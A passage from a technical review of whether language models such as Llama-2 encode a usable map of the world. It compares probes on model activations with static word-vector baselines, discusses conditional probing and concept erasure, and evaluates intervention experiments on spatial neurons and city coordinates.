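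Static vectors share some of the activations' ordering of places within countries, especially from east to west. Removing the baseline lowers the share of within-country variance that Llama-2-7B explains from about 30 to 21 per cent for latitude and from 28 to 15 per cent for longitude. If the static vectors have no relevant information that the activations lack, they alone could explain roughly the 9 and 13 points lost. That would correspond to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.36, several times higher than GloVe's scores under the world probe but clearly below Llama-2-7B's. Fitting a probe directly to the country-free static vectors would test this estimate.

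### Giving one probe both sources

Barenholtz tested, for probes trained on the whole world, the assumption that static vectors add nothing to the activations. He scaled the two kinds of vector to a comparable spread, concatenated them and trained a probe on the result. For Llama-2-7B, the combined vector has 4,396 entries, 300 of them from the static vector. Adding the static vectors left R² unchanged, at 0.88 for both coordinates in Llama-2-7B and at 0.76 and 0.79 in Pythia-2.8B. No within-country correlation rose by more than 0.01. A linear probe can therefore learn from the activations almost everything about coordinates that it can learn from the static vectors.

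Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure. They were concerned with representations that contain exactly what a baseline lacks. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "play". Most words leave little doubt, so this representation would score lower than a plain word vector, and subtracting the two scores would make it look worthless. They proposed training one probe on both sources and another on the baseline alone:

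$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

Here *B* is the baseline's vector, $\phi(X)$ is the representation under study, the square brackets join two vectors end to end, and Perf is the score of a probe trained on the joined vector. The zeros in the second term take the place of the representation. This measure counts whatever the representation adds to the baseline and does not penalize it for lacking information that the baseline has.

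The measure depends on which source counts as the baseline. Barenholtz's scores, with R² as Perf, give the following gains.

| Baseline | Source added | Gain in R², latitude | Gain in R², longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | GloVe | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| Pythia-2.8B | GloVe | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |

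A linear probe can get from the activations whatever coordinate information it can get from GloVe, along with much that GloVe lacks. So Llama-2-7B's lead over GloVe does not come from an entirely different set of clues. This also means that ordinary excess accuracy was the right measure for this pair, because subtracting the separate scores gives the same 0.41 and 0.35.

For entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B, the two measures could differ widely. The excess accuracy is zero, but the gap in median error suggests that probes on the two sources make different errors, so a joint probe might score well above 0.79. If it stayed at 0.79, the case for treating the sources as equivalent would be much stronger. Barenholtz's joint probes use averaged word vectors, so this comparison still has to be done.

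Conditioning on a baseline can also change conclusions about layers. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained after probing RoBERTa. When the probe received only one layer, the uncertainty rose from 0.117 bits at layer 4 to 0.126 at layer 7, which on its own would suggest that the network was losing the information. When the probe also received the token embeddings, the uncertainty was 0.109 bits at both layers, so layer 7 had lost only information that the embeddings could supply. For place names, the same method could show at which layer the model adds information about location that the name's tokens do not provide.

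Their work measures the gain in bits rather than R² because it defines usable information by how well the best predictor from a chosen family assigns probabilities. The choice of family matters because, with unlimited predictors, no layer could add anything to the name itself. With linear predictors and normally distributed errors of fixed variance, their measure is proportional to the reduction in squared error, so R² is a natural substitute for coordinates. In theory the gain can't be negative, since a probe can give the added inputs zero weight, but on held-out places it can fall slightly below zero when those inputs lead to overfitting.

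### Why the two methods agree

Conditional probing and residualisation measure the same quantity if the probes are linear. With ordinary regressions and plenty of data,

$$R^2(\text{residual}) = R^2(\text{both sources}) - R^2(\text{static vectors})$$

The subtraction removes every linear relation between the activations and the static vectors, so the residual contains exactly what the activations add to those vectors. Since Llama-2-7B and the static vectors together score 0.88, this formula predicts residual scores of 0.41 and 0.35 after removing GloVe, 0.34 and 0.31 after removing Word2Vec, and about 0.29 after removing fastText. Barenholtz's range of 0.27 to 0.39 is very close, although he used ridge regressions and held-out places.

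The fall from 0.88 is predictable from the static vectors' own score and the fact that appending them to the activations adds nothing. It is therefore not separate evidence that word associations underlie the model's accuracy. The new finding is that the activations include the static vectors' information about location.

The formula also gives a lower limit for an experiment with entity vectors. On places that have an entity vector, Llama-2-7B alone scores 0.89 and 0.90, and a joint probe should do at least as well. The entity vectors score 0.79, so removing them should leave an R² of at least about 0.10.

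### Removing too little and too much

All these maps are linear, so the residual may still contain word associations. If Llama-2 represents "Los Angeles" as one city and retrieves associations with it, those associations stay in the residual, even though they may be the same kind of information that an entity vector provides. The remaining score of 0.27 to 0.39 measures what the activations add to word averages, which may still be association.

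Subtracting the country averages may also leave information about the country in the activations. A linear probe can no longer tell the countries apart, but the activations for French places could still be more tightly clustered than those for Brazilian ones, or vary along different directions. A nonlinear probe could use such differences. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) hid concepts from particular nonlinear classifiers, but the protection did not carry over to other kinds. They regard the complete erasure of nonlinearly encoded concepts as an open problem. In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) reported better nonlinear erasure by keeping the altered vectors close to those that natural inputs produce. Applying their method to countries would be a stricter test of what remains when a probe can't identify the country.

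Removing one thing also damages whatever correlates with it. In the simplest case, which *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes, two directions of length 1 have a dot product of *ρ*, and projecting out one leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − *ρ*². At *ρ* = 0.7, about half of the squared length is gone. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied a method that repeatedly trains a classifier for an unwanted concept and removes the direction it uses. The more closely the concept correlated with the main task, the more of the task's own features the method destroyed, until the main classifier did no better than chance. Word associations and location correlate strongly, which is why the coordinate probe works on static vectors.

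A random control doesn't reveal this damage. *LEACE* includes an experiment that removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B with two methods, both of which guarantee that no linear classifier can recover it. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with the first method and to 3.24 with the second. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. This control was the same for both methods, so it could not show that the second did far more damage to other features. *LEACE* concludes that using the second method alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

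Barenholtz's subtraction changes the activations about as little as a linear method can while removing their correlation with the static vectors. In ordinary regression, subtracting the prediction is the smallest such change in squared distance. A better linear method would therefore not solve the problem, which is that the subtraction removes anything about a place that a map and word associations both predict, whichever of the two it came from.

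## What accuracy above the baselines would show

Llama-2-7B locates places more accurately than every set of static vectors that Barenholtz tried, including vectors for places already identified. Getting from that lead to an internal model of the world takes an argument with five premises:

1. A linear probe can predict the coordinates of held-out places from a language model's activations.
2. The same probe does worse on word statistics.
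3. The difference exists because the activations contain a layout of locations, which richer word associations would not produce.
4. The language model uses this layout when it predicts text.
5. The layout concerns the places themselves, and not just the way people write about them.

Nobody in the dispute sets out the argument in full. Gurnee and Tegmark come closest, but they conclude less than their critics sometimes suggest. They describe representations of space and time as "basic ingredients" of a dynamic causal world model, not as such a model themselves. They conjecture that a fuller causal model rests on these ingredients, but say they have not shown this. Even this weaker claim depends on the premise that the language model uses the layout, since a layout it never uses isn't an ingredient of its world model.

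### What the critics accept and reject

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the paper in his newsletter in 2023. He has little doubt about the results but objects that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He points out that older and simpler methods had already recovered rough geography from text, and that discovering that Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas doesn't require a large language model. He would call something a model only if a system can use it for other purposes, such as navigation or answering new questions.

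Some of Marcus's complaints apply more to the probe than to the language model. He mocks the map for putting dozens of cities in the Atlantic, but a least-squares regression will put a city there whenever its name fits both Europe and America. He also cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis's remark that the map doesn't reflect the fact that longitude wraps around. That problem comes from the longitude scale Gurnee and Tegmark chose for the probe, and jacob_drori's probe avoided it by predicting positions in three dimensions. Neither of these replies to Marcus shows that the model uses the map.

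Barenholtz rejects the inference from a probe's accuracy to a spatial layout inside the model, but he doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. He writes that language models' lead over static vectors could come from a more sophisticated encoding of word associations or from something of a different kind, and his comparisons can't fully separate the two. He asks researchers to report static-vector results alongside every decoding result, and to describe the kind of advantage as well as its size.

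### When the statistics themselves follow location

Gurnee and Tegmark present superficial statistics and a world model as alternatives. The theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which the statistics already follow location, suggests that one doesn't rule out the other, although they don't say so. They do credit language models with "a form of perceptual grounding" learned from text alone, giving the example of hues arranged as a colour wheel.

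On this theory, static vectors have a geographic layout but involve no processing of the name in context. If probes on them were as accurate as probes on a language model's activations, that would show that such processing isn't necessary for that accuracy, but not whether both contain a map or neither does.

One could defend the contrast by replying that a pattern can match geography without being a map. A railway company's table of ticket sales between towns reflects distance, and someone could draw a rough map from it, but the table doesn't serve as a map until somebody uses it as one. This reply seems right, and it makes the premise about use more important than any gap in R².

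### Four explanations for the lead

Llama-2's lead over static vectors could come from more training text, better identification of the place, recall of the place's country, or a metric layout, meaning that one can work out distances and directions between places from the activations. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
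|---|---|---|
| More training text | Static vectors trained on the language model's own corpus match its accuracy | A large gap remains when both have learned from the same corpus |
| Better identification | The lead shrinks on names with only one plausible referent | The lead is just as large on those names |
| Recall of the country | Inside a single country, activations do no better than static vectors | The lead persists inside countries, and inside states or provinces |
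| Metric layout | Activations give correct relative positions in areas missing from the probe's training data, and entity vectors do not | Entity vectors pass the same test equally well |

Researchers could run the corpus test on Pythia but not on Llama-2, whose training text Meta has not released. Barenholtz's results suggest that the amount of text matters less than one might think. He also averaged the word vectors that Wikipedia2Vec learns alongside its entity vectors over each name. These averages score 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude, compared with 0.48 and 0.55 for GloVe on the same places, although GloVe learned from more text (6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news).

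The same vectors give the best available estimate of how much identification raises the scores. Replacing Wikipedia2Vec's averaged word vectors with its entity vectors raises the scores from 0.61 and 0.66 to 0.79 for both coordinates. Both kinds of vector come from the same tool and text, which removes most other differences, though only the entity vectors learn directly from links between articles. The gains of 0.18 and 0.13 are a little under half of Llama-2-7B's lead over GloVe. Treating a name as a unit is not enough to produce these gains, since Barenholtz found that replacing averaged word vectors with Word2Vec's phrase vectors changed R² by at most 0.01.

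Llama-2-7B still beats the entity vectors by about 0.10 in R². Identifying the place a name refers to can't explain this remaining gap, because each entity vector already belongs to the right place. Recall of the country could explain it, since knowing the country is enough for an R² of 0.96. Country recall can't explain why probes still order places within countries after the country averages are removed, but recall of the state or province could.

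A metric layout is the most interesting explanation and the hardest to test, partly because a map doesn't have to be metric. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a network with GPT-2's architecture, trained on random walks through Manhattan. Each intersection has its own direction in the activations, and these directions also encode which moves are legal from there. Nearby intersections tend to have similar directions, but the tendency is weak. The network seems to store its street map mainly as a set of connections, which would support route-finding even if a coordinate probe did badly.

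*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate stored connections from stored positions, using family trees described in a prompt. It transplants part of the activations from one prompt into another, then checks which kind of information the model's answers follow. The results suggest that both kinds coexist. A similar experiment on towns could show whether a model stores "Lyon is near Geneva" as a link or works it out from the positions of Lyon and Geneva.

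### Information, use and error

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a network's activations represent something. Roughly, the activations must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the thing.

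A successful probe bears on the first criterion, carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the idea with smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. If representing something means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world, and probes are the right tool for testing whether they do. But GloVe vectors also carry information about location, so this criterion alone does not separate Llama-2 from the baselines.

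Harding defines use relative to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, because the same activations may represent something for one task and not for another. The restriction is useful for coordinates, because a model could use a location to name the country but ignore it when estimating a distance. An experiment on the first task therefore provides little evidence about the second.

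Davis suggested to Marcus a way to use the probe's errors to test whether the language model uses the map. A researcher would choose a North American city that the probe puts in the Atlantic, then ask the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly. Davis argues that if the answer does not reflect the wrong position, the model is not using the map, and he is very confident that it is not.

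Suppose the probe puts Boston 1,000 kilometres too close to London. The true distance is about 5,300 kilometres. If the model answered 4,300, that would be good evidence that it computes distances from the position the probe reads. An answer of 5,300 would be harder to interpret. The model might not use that position, it might have memorized this well-known distance from its training text, or the probe might have misread a position that the model represents correctly. The test would therefore work better on thousands of pairs of obscure towns whose distances don't appear in any text. Researchers could then check whether the model's errors match the probe's in size and direction. No one appears to have published such a test.

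A separate question is whether the layout represents places or only text about places. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between internal states and the world is too easy to find to count as representation by itself. The system must also exploit the match, which means that its processing responds to the relations between the internal states and its success depends on how well those relations fit the world. Williams warns that a model may instead exploit a match between its activations and word statistics, and that its activations may match the world only because those statistics do.

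What counts as success depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard yet. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it is still the best prediction of what people will write. Gurnee and Tegmark used base versions of Llama-2, trained only to predict text, so "Warsaw" would count as success for those models. Williams points out that further training on human ratings supports a different description of the task. For base models, then, the useful evidence would come from cases where what people write differs from the actual geography.

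### Two space neurons and one time neuron

Static vectors produce no output, so comparing a model with them cannot show that the model uses a location. Showing this requires experiments that change the model's internal state and measure the effect on its output.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. When they projected the activations onto the weights of the best-matching neurons, the results correlated with the places' true locations. They call this very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses spatial and temporal features, because the neurons were trained only to predict the next token. A correlation with location doesn't show that the model uses these features, so they also intervened on a few neurons in Llama-2-7B.

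Their only experiment that steered the model's answers concerned time. They chose a neuron in layer 19 that tracks the release dates of artworks and entertainment, with a correlation of 0.77. They fixed its activation at a series of values on every token while the model completed a sentence saying that a given work "was written in 19". Changing this value alone changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They plotted nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

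For location, they only switched neurons off. They set two space neurons to zero, one at a time, ran the model on a set of Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages where each change worsened next-token prediction most.

All ten passages for the first neuron are about climate. In seven, the next token was a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna or "Am" for tropical monsoon. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which in the usual logarithmic units means that the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. For the second neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten passages, including a passage that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. In two others, it was "Western" or "Southern".

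These results show that the neurons affect predictions about regions, but regional association alone could explain them. In six of the seven passages with a climate code, the preceding words already call the climate tropical, and "Am" is by definition the code for a "tropical monsoon climate". A neuron that responded to words about tropical weather would cause the same losses without carrying any information about the place's location. "Europe" names a whole continent, and static vectors can also predict a place's continent fairly well.

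The lists also show only the passages that were hurt most. Switching off any neuron will hurt some passages more than others, and Gurnee and Tegmark report neither the average loss nor the effect of switching off random neurons. A spatial version of their time experiment would be more informative. If raising one neuron's value moved the model's answers steadily north through one region after another, regional association would be a much less natural explanation.

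### Editing a city's coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) went further in *More than Correlation* by editing the location that a probe reads. They used two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. Their list covered cities in 100 countries, and they added the administrative district to each name to distinguish, for example, London, Ontario, from London, England.

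They first trained probes to predict the cities' coordinates from the activations. Then they changed a city's activation *h* in small steps:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

*L* is the error between the probe's output and the coordinates the researchers want, so each step moves the output closer to those coordinates, and reversing the sign moves it away.

Chen and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict each city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the model's activations towards the true coordinates improved the classifier's accuracy, moving them away reduced it, and random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

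The other experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and its district and continued "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name, using 80 steps, and measured how the prediction changed. A logit is the score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.

| Direction of the edit | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy | Mean change in the correct country's logit |
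|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true coordinates | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true coordinates | −0.4959 | −0.6984 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representations. They suspect that the gains were small because the model was already performing close to its capacity. But accuracy fell by 0.4959 to nearly zero, so the model must have started at about 50 per cent, with plenty of room to improve. If the model computed the country from the location that the probe reads, supplying the correct location should have fixed many of its mistakes, but it fixed fewer than two per thousand cities. The gain was tiny, though it was consistent over 100 repetitions and therefore statistically significant.

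The large losses are also weak evidence. The probe's error has no upper limit, so 80 steps away from the true location may push the activation far outside the range the rest of the network can process. Random changes of the same size might do as much damage. Chen and colleagues report a random-noise control for the classifier but not for the next-word test.

Using the country as the outcome has a deeper problem, because a model with no map could also produce the shift from Asia to South America. Suppose the model has only the country lookup that Gurnee and Tegmark worried about, so the probe weights each country's direction by its longitude. For a linear probe, the edit always runs along these weights. Moving the reading west therefore increases the activation along every western country's direction and decreases it along every eastern one's.

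For example, if the edit subtracts 0.01 times the weights, the changes are +0.64 for Argentina at 64 degrees west, +0.53 for Brazil at 53 degrees west, −1.28 for South Korea at 128 degrees east and −1.38 for Japan at 138 degrees east. The geographic pattern in these changes comes entirely from the probe's weights. The experiment is evidence that information about countries affects the output, but it can't show that the model stores countries in a geographic arrangement.

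### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

Later work has intervened on several kinds of spatial information, but apparently not on the decoded coordinates of real places. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B processes distance. They wrote several versions of a prompt about each of 249 places in the United Kingdom with more than 50,000 inhabitants. One version said that the place was "located near the city of", and the others gave distances from five to a thousand miles. They copied activations from the "near" prompt into the others and measured whether the next-token prediction became more like the one for the "near" prompt.

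Copying had the strongest effect at the end of the number, such as "hundred", in the early layers. The effect was weaker and more diffuse at "miles from". Longer distances generally gave larger effects, with "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" as exceptions. The results, which De Sabbata and colleagues call preliminary, show where in the network the stated distance matters, but whether the model then names cities at that distance was not tested.

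Experiments on imaginary scenes have produced stronger effects. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found directions for the relative positions of objects and steered the model along them. The model's answers changed as intended in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", and in 79 for "right". Steering depth worked less well, with 62 successes for "in front" and 5 for "behind". If the model stored depth as a single axis, steering either way along it should have worked about equally well.

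*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also found that copying activations in the middle layers reliably shifted answers in spatial reasoning tasks, but it describes the representations as "fragmented, and weakly integrated into decision-making". The best probes had an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40, and the spatial features for different kinds of task overlapped little. So the models used spatial information in these tasks but did not have one general-purpose map.

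*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) offers a good template for a test on real places, although it concerns which language a model writes in. It pushes activations along the language direction, removes that direction in a separate test, and compares the results with random pushes of the same length. For a linear latitude probe with weights *w*, the smallest change that raises the predicted latitude by Δ degrees is

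$$h' = h + \Delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

One could move Lyon three degrees north in this way and ask the model which large town is nearby. If the model uses a metric layout, its answer should shift towards Troyes or Reims. If the probe relies on country directions, the same change should make northern countries more likely and leave the ranking of French towns mostly unchanged. The random pushes would show how much disruption to expect from any change of that length.

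The test would also need several prompts, because a latitude direction that works in one prompt might fail or reverse in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering along the same direction had opposite effects on some questions, depending on whether they followed an empty prompt or a long conversation.

### Misleading associations and unnamed places

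Barenholtz calls for tests on items whose location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Paris, Texas, is an obvious example, but it mainly tests identification, and entity vectors already separate it from the French capital. A harder test would use places whose associations are misleading even after they have been identified. Texts about Stanley, in the Falkland Islands, share much of their vocabulary with texts about Britain, and texts about Cayenne, in French Guiana, share much of theirs with texts about France.

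A source that relies on these associations should place Stanley too close to Britain and Cayenne too close to France. One could measure how far each prediction errs in that direction and compare Llama-2 with the entity vectors. If Llama-2's errors of this kind were much smaller than its general accuracy would suggest, richer associations would be a less plausible explanation for its lead. They could still explain it, though, because texts about Stanley also mention penguins and Argentina.

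A prompt can fully control for the associations. Consider "Velm lies 200 kilometres north of Alice Springs" and "Alice Springs lies 200 kilometres north of Velm", where Velm is an invented town. The sentences contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical, but they place Velm at points 400 kilometres apart. Both points are in Australia's Northern Territory, so recalling the country or territory does not help. Researchers could add "The town of Velm" after each sentence and probe the activation at the last token. The decoded position should move further from Alice Springs as the stated distance grows. Success would show that the model can compute a position from a description, but not that it learned a map of the world in training.

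Another approach puts the distances in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although the training text never named it. Counts of word pairs contain little of this information. If the code appears equally often with every known city, and the distances are round numbers that recur with many cities, the counts don't record which distance belongs to which city.

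The model could still get this result without a metric layout. Ordinary text gives the distances from Paris to many other cities, so the model could have matched the new distances with ones it remembered. A stricter version would place the code in open country, at a spot whose distances to cities don't appear in ordinary text. The training data would include its distances to three known cities, which are enough to fix its position, and the test would ask for its distance to a fourth. The model could work out that distance from a metric layout, but not by matching remembered distances.
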